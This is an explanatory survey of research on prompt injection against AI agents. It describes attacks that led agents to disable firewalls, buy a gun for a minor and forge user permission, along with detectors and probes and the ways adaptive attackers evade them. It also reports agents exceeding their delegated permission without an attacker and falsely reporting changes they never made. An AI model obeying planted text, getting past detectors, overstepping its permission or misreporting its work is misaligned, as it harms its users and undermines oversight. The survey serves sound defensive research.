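In most of the experiments on people, the researchers had already steered the assistant, so the results don't show how difficult the steering is for an outsider. Red-teamers measure that difficulty by playing the attacker. They plant text where an agent will read it and record whether the agent does what they wanted. The largest tests have used goals that any user would immediately reject, but several smaller ones have used requests that could come from an honest colleague.

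### What a success rate counts

A typical test needs a harmless task from a user, a place for the attacker's text, a target action, and a judge to decide whether the agent took that action. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but testers differ on what counts as an attempt. It may be one message, a session of several messages, or a whole scenario in which the attacker can try dozens of times.

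The success rate in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, a public competition held in March and April 2025, depends heavily on what the successes are divided by. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prizes, according to Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions, and a session could apparently contain several attempts.

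A low rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* at 0.5%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. When Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of the competition's successful attacks, most agents broke nearly every rule in the test within 10 to 100 attempts.

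Indirect prompt injection, which places the attack in outside material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made by the user in the chat. Every attack aimed to make the agent break an explicit rule. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user even though the agent had information showing that the user was 14. Explicit rules make it easier to judge whether an attack succeeded, but most employees would recognise such a purchase as wrong without help.

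### A competition in which attacks had to stay hidden

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a later competition, also run by the security company Gray Swan, that used only planted text. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response.

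Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation. The attacker could read the conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and filled in one passage, such as the body of an email. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action. In 34 of them, a language model also scored the agent's final answer, and the attack failed if the answer revealed it. Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because users tend to see only the final answer.

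Attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. But they still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, roughly 324 attempts per scenario would have beaten it in about 30 scenarios. The successes therefore clustered in certain scenarios, perhaps partly because participants spread their efforts unevenly. An employer whose work resembled one of those scenarios would face a much higher risk than the 0.5% average.

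Agents took the harmful action more often than these rates imply. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer passed the judge in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5's final answer passed in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. An agent's own account of its work can therefore sometimes expose a hidden action. It is less likely to expose an injected recommendation, because the attacker wants the user to see the advice and needs to hide only the reason for it.

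The harmful actions were related to the agent's work but always clearly undesirable for the user. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read, and an agent fixing a bug might add a backdoor to the program. Dziemian and colleagues didn't vary how well the action fitted the task, leaving that to future work, so the competition can't show whether attacks become easier as their goals become more plausible.

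The planted text, by contrast, was often strange. The most reusable attack told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and near-copies of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A person who read the source material would probably have noticed something wrong. Participants had little reason to write more naturally, because the judges saw what the agent did but not the planted text.

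Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. They also asked companies to switch off any additional filters. However, the averages include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker could do better. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

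### Turning off a firewall

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's files, email and chat apps. The tests ran on a real server with test accounts. One of the five attack goals was to make the agent turn off the firewall and automatic security updates. Some of the planted texts presented the harmful action as routine maintenance, and others invented a series of approvals for it.

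Across 169 attacks, the success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Email attacks succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, while all 15 group chat attacks worked on all five models. Those 15 included the firewall goal once in each of three chat apps, so every model must have turned off the firewall all three times.

OpenClaw was partly at fault because it passed messages from other members of a group chat to the model with the same label as the user's messages. As with the summary buttons on company websites, the model received an attacker's words as the user's own request.

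Zhao and colleagues then stopped every attack on one model by filtering its inputs and checking each tool call before it ran. They wrote some of the rules specifically for these attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the defense would stop new ones. The tool-call check also can't catch an agent that only advises an administrator to turn off the firewall, because that advice involves no tool call.

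### An attacker that learns from refusals

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a more ordinary request, which was for an email assistant to send a reply confirming something like a meeting or the receipt of a document. The user had asked the assistant only to read messages, for example to summarise those about a legal review, so the assistant had no permission to send anything. The attacker could not use hidden commands and had to make it seem that the user had already given permission.

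This was an *adaptive attack*, meaning the attacker revised it in response to the agent it faced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both attacker and target.

1. The attacking model read the assistant's instructions and wrote an email.
2. The assistant handled the email under the user's read-only request.
3. A judging model scored the response and noted whether the assistant had attributed the permission to the user or only to the sender.
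4. The attacking model used this feedback to rewrite the email and tried again, up to 15 times.

The researchers ran this loop three times for each of 150 scenarios. They counted a scenario as a success if any of up to 45 emails led the assistant to send a message. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, while the original, unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67%, or one in 150. Extra tries explain only part of the increase, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

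The successful emails most often contained false evidence that the user had already given permission. In one example, the assistant recognised the original email as a prompt injection because the sender was the only source for the claimed permission. After reading the revised email, the assistant described the same permission as something the user had explicitly stated. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

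The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacking model could read the assistant's instructions, and those instructions told the assistant to send appropriate emails without asking the user first. If the assistant had asked, the user could have said that the permission was false. An unwanted confirmation is also less serious than an open firewall. But the reply would have been normal if the user had wanted it, so this test is closer to the problem of plausible advice than either competition is.

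In a second version, the attacking model was supposed to use only persuasion. It could argue that a delay would harm the user or that other departments had already confirmed, as an honest colleague might. These emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases. The GPT-5.2 figure overstates the effect of persuasion, because the attacking model sometimes broke its rules and claimed that the user had agreed.

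### Exceeding permission without an attacker

Agents can also go beyond what a user has authorised when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios involving email, coding, project management and finance. In each, a user let the agent handle certain kinds of request from a particular person, without listing what was excluded. That person then asked for something outside the permission, either straight away or after up to ten legitimate requests.

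| Model | Carried out the request with no history | Carried it out after legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more cautious. The earlier requests probably helped by giving examples of what the user had meant. An employer might therefore want to watch a new agent most closely in its first weeks.

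All the earlier requests in this experiment were honest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who controlled those requests could gradually change what the agent accepts as normal. Something similar may have happened to the people at the company that approved 14 fraudulent transfers over several weeks.

In another 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email with two requests. The user had authorised one, an internal job such as creating a ticket, but not the other, which was to send the outsider a message, such as one confirming a commitment to a vendor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unapproved message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The agents seem to have treated permission for the internal job as permission to send the message too.

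When the user added one sentence saying that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. The agents still completed the internal job. It is hard for an employer to know which boundaries to state, because a rule about outside email would not cover a request to widen access to a database. If the employer states too many, the agent may refuse useful work.

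The agents exceeded their permission in up to 65% of scenarios with no attacker present. An employer who finds an agent recommending something outside its delegation should therefore check the recommendation, but can't infer much about whether an attack caused it.

### Changing the grounds for a decision

An attacker can change how an agent reaches its answer without changing the user's goal. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, tested this on models that classified emails as spam or legitimate, and on similar tasks with toxic comments and film reviews. The planted text supplied false criteria for the decision, chosen so that the item would fail them, and an invented line of reasoning that led to the wrong label. It contained no instruction about which label to choose.

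Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\frac{|\{i \in S : f(x_i + s_i) \neq y_i\}|}{|S|}$$

where *S* is the set of items that the model *f* classified correctly without an attack, *x* is the item, *s* is the planted text and *y* is the correct label. The definition leaves out items that the model would have got wrong anyway.

The attack changed about 94% to 96% of correct answers from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt did not help. These instructions were much more effective against a crude attack that told the model to disregard its task, and in one case cut that attack's success rate from 98.7% to 4.7%.

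Training a model to resist injection helped more. When given false criteria, a model with SecAlign training changed 15.2% of its correct answers about toxic comments, 22.8% about reviews and 55.3% about spam. False criteria usually changed more answers than attacks that tried to replace the user's task, but one of those attacks, which changed the subject gradually, did better on spam, at 84.8%.

Gemma kept following the user's other instructions. When Liu and colleagues added four small requirements to the spam task, such as a particular output format, it met three of them 98% of the time under this attack. Under the cruder attacks, it met each less than half the time. An employer who checked only that the agent was still doing its job would miss the problem. It was easier to detect in the model's internal activity, where attention to the user's instruction fell when the false criteria were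 present.

In the packaging example, a planted text could present weekly delivery as the deciding factor for the contract. The agent would still compare the quotes, and Supplier B would win on a criterion that an honest buyer might also have used. The purchasing department would have to ask where the criterion came from to find the problem.

The experiment used fairly small models and tasks with a known correct answer. Larger agents might question the criteria more often. Success would also be harder to measure when the task is choosing suppliers, because two honest buyers can weigh price and delivery differently and reach different conclusions.

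### Sellers steering a personal agent

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller controlled only the text attached to its own product. They recorded what the agent recommended and whether a simulated user accepted the recommendation. GPT-5 was the agent in three simulated environments, and the figures below are averages over six models that played the user.

| Environment | Seller's text | Agent recommended the product | Agent recommended it and cited the user's own information | User accepted |
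|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Neutral | 42.9% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| PARE | Steering | 99.8% | 99.8% | 86.9% |
| TGL | Neutral | 47.5% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| TGL | Steering | 95.6% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Neutral | 36.0% | 36.0% | 27.0% |
| ProPerSim | Steering | 73.5% | 73.5% | 60.6% |

The seller's text told the agent to focus on the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The personal connection increased acceptance the most. When GPT-5 also played the user in PARE, acceptance rose from 43.8% with text that only drew attention to the product to 79.9% with text that also asked for a personal connection. When the text asked for offers of help instead of that connection, acceptance fell to 34.0%, even though the agent recommended the product almost every time.

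A reason based on the user's own information can suggest that a seller has steered the agent, but not in a system that personalises all its advice. In PARE, agents almost never gave such a reason for recommending the product without steering, and always did with it. In ProPerSim, the agent automatically receives stored information about the user, and every recommendation of the product drew on that information whether or not the seller had steered the agent. An employer would need to know how often its own agent gives personal reasons before treating one as suspicious.

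Steering led some users to accept the seller's product even when it was worse and more expensive than the alternatives, although less often than when it was competitive. The product always met the user's basic requirements, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can get users to accept an unsuitable product.

Wang and colleagues also studied 25 longer conversations in which the outside party wanted the user to do something such as join an event or take on unpaid work. With GPT-5 in both roles, steering raised the number of conversations in which the agent supported this goal from 8 to 23, but the user fully agreed in only 6, up from 2. Users who can object and ask questions may be harder to persuade than those who see a single proposal, but these users were models too, and the tasks were different.

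### Injection results for newer models

Developers have reported low attack success rates for newer models. In Anthropic's published tests, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously called the Mythos 5 result the best yet on that benchmark.

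In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks, which plant instructions in text the model reads, succeeded far more often than direct attacks from a hostile user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure how likely a company using the model is to suffer a breach.

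These averages don't show how the models handle plausible goals. If the Gray Swan benchmark follows the design of the company's competition, its goals fit the task but are still plainly unwanted. Chang and colleagues' rewritten injections sometimes worked on GPT-5.6-Luna where the originals had failed, which suggests that plausible goals need their own test. A low score for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would therefore be reassuring about injected recommendations only if the test reported results for plausible goals separately.

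The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### False messages in company records

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 newer models on material that looked like ordinary company records. The models had access to simulated versions of products such as Slack, Salesforce and the support system Zendesk. The simulator is a commercial product of the company Eon. Each model attempted 41 office tasks three times, and the software blocked and recorded any change the model tried to make.

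In one task, a user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels for recent updates first. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but planted messages in both channels said that it had been reopened. The models reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs, and 16 of the 19 models did so at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct status in all three of its runs, and in one it pointed out that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

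Some of these errors are understandable. The user had asked the agent to look in Slack, and a colleague can reopen a problem there before anyone updates the ticket. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote in its notes that Slack and Zendesk conflicted, which would have given a careful reader a reason to check, but it still reported the ticket as open.

An agent that distrusted every Slack message would also make mistakes. In another task, a Slack message and an internal note said that the company now shared a certain risk score with customers, and the correct response was to believe them. Sadon and colleagues also included "safe twins", tasks that look like the harmful ones except that the records support the request. For example, a customer's claim to a 20% credit was false in one version and approved by staff in the other. Models wrongly refused a safe twin in only seven runs, so most of their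 errors came from believing or doing too much.

Overall, 40% of the runs that produced an answer contained some violation. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were among the four best models, with violation rates of 22% to 24%, while Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 38%. These rates cover both successful injections and other errors, such as sending confidential data to a customer. Models followed planted material in 266 runs, and every model did so at least once.

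False claims were slightly more common, appearing in 290 runs. In a typical case, the system rejected a change, but the agent told a customer or colleague that it had made the change. No attacker had asked the agent to lie. A false statement in an agent's report is therefore a reason to check its work, but weak evidence that someone has steered the agent.

The benchmark also included a request for permission expansion, in which a user pressed the agent to give someone administrator access to the company's cloud account, although no record showed that anyone had approved it. Sadon and colleagues do not give a separate result for this task. They classified only 13 runs in the whole benchmark as actions against policy, and almost all of those were attempts to delete records that the company had to keep. This suggests that the models rarely tried to grant the access. But the user was openly pushy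 and no approval was on record, whereas an attacker with write access to company records could plant a false approval.

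## Tests of detectors that read the text or the model's internal state

Red-teaming shows whether an agent obeys planted text. A company can also run a detector alongside the agent to find out when such text is present. Some detectors read the emails, web pages and tool outputs that reach the agent, while others read the numerical activity inside the agent's model. Most look for an attack in the material behind the advice rather than in the advice itself.

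### How an injection classifier works

An *injection classifier* is usually a small language model that gives each text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that is more likely to be an injection. Developers train it on texts labelled as injections or as harmless, adjusting the model until its scores match the labels. The company then chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags everything that scores above it. A common method is to run the classifier on ordinary text and choose the threshold that flags 1% of it.

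At a given threshold, a classifier has a miss rate (the share of injections it fails to flag) and a false alarm rate. Raising the threshold increases the first and lowers the second. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a random injection} > \text{score of a random harmless text})$$

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of training texts. If nearly all the training injections contain a command to ignore earlier instructions, the classifier can do well by recognising that command. It may then have little basis for classifying an email that doesn't contain one.

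### Emails that differ by one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers on emails of this kind. They used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of almost identical business emails on ordinary subjects such as expense reports and supplier agreements. One email in each pair contained a clause claiming that the user or a company policy had already authorised the user's AI assistant to reply. In the other, the sender said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Both emails mentioned the assistant, so a classifier could not tell them apart by that mention alone.

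Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 on these emails, and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, had 0.59. Guessing would give 0.5, so the older version gave the harmless email the higher score slightly more often than not.

The classifiers had a nearly impossible task because they saw only the email, not what the user had told the assistant. Without that information, even a careful person could not have known whether the user had authorised a reply. A classifier could pass the test by flagging every claim of prior approval, but it would then also flag many honest office emails. The result still matters to employers because many products screen incoming text without looking at the user's request.

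### A model trained to resist injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and to SecAlign-70B, the same model with extra training to resist injection. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so neither model should have sent any replies.

| Model | Replied to neutral emails | Replied to emails claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
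| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The model with the extra training sent many more unauthorised replies. False claims of authority explain little of the difference, since they raised each model's rate by only three or four percentage points. Both models often replied when the sender had made no claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training dealt with obvious injection patterns, or assumed a simpler setting in which outside text should never lead to an action. The assistant in this test had instructions to send email whenever appropriate, which required more judgement.

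In a separate test, Llama and SecAlign had to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. The emails came from LLMail-Inject, a collection of injections that people wrote for a public challenge. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of about 4,300 injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A model that has learned to disregard planted text may also fail to warn the user about it. The test covered only one pair of models, so other forms of safety training may not have the same effect. Comparing the two as detectors would also require knowing how often each flagged harmless emails.

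### Confident misses

Companies often treat a low score from a classifier as a sign that a text is safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how far they can rely on that score, using two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the security company Protect AI. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then applied the same threshold to different material, in which an instruction followed the text of an email or a table.

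Some of these instructions contained harmful text, such as a scam or misinformation. Others had harmless wording but still took control of the answer, for example by making the model reply in emoji, code or another language.

| Classifier | Missed injections with harmful wording | Missed injections with harmless wording | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 65% | 69% | 40% |
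| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 90% | 97% | 3% |

The missed injections had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007. Any missed injection must score below the detection threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, but most misses scored well below even those. A company that has a person review only the uncertain cases would therefore not see these injections.

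To find out why the classifiers failed, Biswas ran them on the same instructions alone and inside documents. Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to harmful content. Its larger version gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.001 alone and 0.005 inside a document, so it barely detected them in either case.

The Protect AI classifier detected the injected instructions when they stood alone, with an average score of 0.523, but the average fell to 0.070 when they were inside a document. The drop was caused by the ordinary text around the instructions, not by the extra length. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction and 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless filler.

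This second failure is more worrying for office work, because a doctored support ticket or supplier's brochure would be mostly ordinary text. But the test injections were quite unlike workplace advice, because their effects, such as a row of emoji in place of a summary, would be obvious to the user.

The classifiers still missed at least 96% of the harmlessly worded injections after Biswas reset their thresholds on harmless documents of the same kind as the test material, because the injections and harmless documents had overlapping scores. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much better when Biswas asked it whether each text contained an injection, with an AUROC of 0.91 on these injections. It missed about 80% of them at its original threshold, but unlike the classifiers, it could catch many of those with a lower threshold, though with more false alarms.

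A model used as a detector can follow instructions in what it reads. When Biswas added a sentence telling the detector that the content was safe, Qwen's miss rate on a mixed set of attacks rose from 71% to 81%. The other classifiers he tested rated the content as more suspicious, because the added sentence looked like an injection.

Softening an injection's wording can hide it from detectors but also make it less effective at steering the target model. When Biswas had a model rewrite 91 injections as innocuous prose, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, but the share of injections that worked on the target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%.

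### Probes on internal activity

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* takes one such list, *h*, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A probe multiplies each activation it reads by a learned weight in *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Developers learn the weights from labelled examples, as with a text classifier. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations, so companies can use it as a first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

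Kale and Vishwanath examined what probes learn in six open models on simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks from AgentDojo. The usual training method compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversation. Those moments also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. A simple formula using seven such facts, without access to the words or the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so most of their performance could be matched without any information about injections.

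The researchers built fairer comparisons. For each attack, they took a *clean twin*, the same moment of the same task without the injection, and made a *look-alike*, in which a harmless notice replaced the attacker's request but kept its formatting. The third comparison was an instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also retrained the probes with twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table gives the median share of texts that the probes flagged across the six models, at the default threshold of 0.5.

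| What the agent had just read | Usual training, familiar applications | New training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | New training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction for a human | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

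The usual probes had learned to recognise a stage of the conversation and a style of formatting. They had also learned something about the injection, since they still ranked real attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87. Training on better examples raised this to 0.98 in familiar applications, removing much of the problem. In applications not included in training, the probes missed far more of the attacks that had no special formatting.

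Even the retrained probes raised many false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many second checks would be needed for a million tool outputs, of which 1% contained an attack. At the default threshold, the usual probes would send 315,000 outputs to the second check and the retrained probes 74,000. At one second each, the checks would take 88 hours with the usual probes and 21 with the retrained ones. Since only 10,000 outputs contained attacks, at least 64,000 of the retrained probes' alerts would be false. Stricter thresholds considerably reduced the number of checks, and in familiar applications the retrained probes still flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

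AgentDojo's attackers want things like a payment to their own account. Kale and Vishwanath count a text as an injection if it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. If the user has asked how to fix the nightly report, a support ticket that nudges the agent towards wider database access may not meet that definition. The study did not pair tickets like this with their natural look-alikes, honest tickets requesting the same access.

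### Recognising an attack and being influenced by it

How strongly a model registers an injection does not determine whether it follows the injection. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods of reading internal activity on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 attacks, separated the ones it followed from the ones it did not, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

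PIShield is a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction when an injection is present.

| Method and model | AUROC on attacks that succeeded | AUROC on attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
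| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at finding attacks that did no harm than the ones that did. Gupta and Tembey attribute this to blatant injections leaving a strong trace of recognition, which lets the model reject them, while subtler ones leave a weaker trace but influence the answer more. An employer who sees only an overall score could therefore buy a detector that mostly catches attacks the agent would have resisted. Subtle injections are also the most likely to produce plausible advice.

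The explanation is reasonable but unproven. The researchers had strengthened some of the successful attacks by adding text that made the instruction sound authoritative, so the two groups may have differed in wording and length as well as in outcome. They also did not test harmless look-alikes, which had exposed the weakness of the probes in the other study. Many of their attacks were requests for things like passwords or the model's hidden instructions.

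Attention may be less informative about supplier advice, because an agent comparing three quotes should attend closely to the suppliers' text. To use this signal, a company would need to know what the agent's attention looks like during honest comparisons, which the experiment did not measure.

### Detectors that take the task into account

The best results come from detectors that consider the user's request along with the outside text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, describe one that examines a document sentence by sentence. An existing model, φ, converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each sentence *s*ⱼ in a document *s*, with a user's request *q*, the detector works from

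$$x_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j),\ \ \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\,\big]$$

where *s*₋ⱼ is the document without that sentence. The first part represents the sentence by itself. The second represents how much the meaning of the request and document together changes when the sentence is present. A small classifier turns *x*ⱼ into a score, and the system deletes suspicious sentences before the agent sees them.

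Liu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. They measured attack success per test case.

| Measure | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, with detector | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks | 59.6% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 3.5% |
| Success of adaptive attacks | 52.5% | 8.0% | 35.1% | 8.6% |
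| User tasks completed without an attack | 65.8% | 57.6% | 46.7% | 36.7% |

These are large reductions, and the detector added almost no running time. Further training on paraphrased attacks reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, with a modest loss of useful work. Even with the basic version, the agent's task completion rate was about eight to ten percentage points lower when nobody was attacking it.

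The attackers in these tests mostly attempted overt theft of money or private data. A request for a bank transfer stands out in a document about travel plans, but an argument that weekly delivery should decide a packaging contract would look normal in a packaging brochure. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that if an attacker works an instruction into a sentence the task needs, the detector can remove it only by deleting the whole sentence.

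*AgentWatcher* takes a slower and more transparent approach. As Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe, it works in two steps.

1. It uses a model's attention to find the few passages that most influenced the agent's latest action.
2. A second model, the monitor, reads those passages with the user's task and a written list of rules about what counts as an injection. It gives a short reason and a verdict.

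On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. Each check took about eight seconds, so the researchers recommend reserving it for risky actions. In adaptive tests on a code-completion task, 3% to 9% of attacks succeeded.

The goals on AgentDojo were again mostly theft, but the researchers also tested the monitor on long documents. There, a quarter of the injections tried to make the model promote a product or company. The rest tried to plant links to fraudulent sites or make the model pretend it could not do the task. Across all these goals, the success rate was at most 6% with the monitor, compared with as much as 89% without a defence. This was the closest any of these detectors came to a test on vendor switching, but the promotions were still intrusions, such as a sponsor's message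 in a piece of code, and the user had not asked for advice about what to buy.

A company can read and change written rules, but it is hard to write rules that separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. One rule treats instructions from a source the user named as harmless, so if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, the monitor should accept the instructions in it. Another exempts any instruction that leads to an action the task requires. The monitor would obstruct ordinary work without such exceptions, but with them it might well accept the malicious ticket in the service-account example, because the administrator asked the agent to read the tickets and wider access does fix the report.

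The exceptions did not prevent every false alarm either. In one test, a user wanted a pencil set, and the agent found an email from Alice asking for a replacement light bulb, to be paid for through her own account. The monitor flagged the email as an injection. Alice's request was harmless, but many people would have been suspicious of it because it included her password and asked for an unrelated purchase.

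### Attackers who adjust to the detector

A detector's results against a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who can keep revising. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and against users who try to bypass a model's safety rules. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 in more than 90% of test scenarios.

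Their automated attacks, like the adaptive attack on the email assistant, used the results of earlier attempts to write the next ones. When attacking a detector, the program also received the detector's score for each attempt. Real attackers often would not have these scores, although they could practise on a copy of any detector whose developer has released it.

Attack success rates exceeded 90% against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and the rate was 71% against PIGuard, another classifier. The researchers also attacked Meta-SecAlign, which belongs to the same family as the safety-trained model in the email tests. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96%.

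Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office information. One presented deleting a file as part of a company's record-keeping policy. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors could not flag such texts, particularly out of context, without raising many more false alarms on harmless material. Attackers trying to evade a detector therefore tend to end up with messages that a colleague might have written.

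These results are from 2025, before the context-aware detector and AgentWatcher. Both newer systems faced adaptive attacks in their developers' own tests and did far better than the earlier systems. Those attacks were automated, however, and people can be more inventive. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selection of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. PIGuard's performance also depended heavily on the attacker. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let 26.7% of adaptive ones succeed. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against it with a different attack and a different agent.

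Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Detectors would easily catch the plain requests behind the summary buttons on company websites.

### How many alerts would be real

A detector that performs well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms at work, because injected recommendations are probably rare. In an invented example, an agent gives 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 are injected. A detector that catches 90% of the injected ones and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag 9 injected recommendations and about 100 legitimate ones.

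| | Recommendations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 9,990 | About 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts are real, or roughly one in twelve. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{injected} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.083$$

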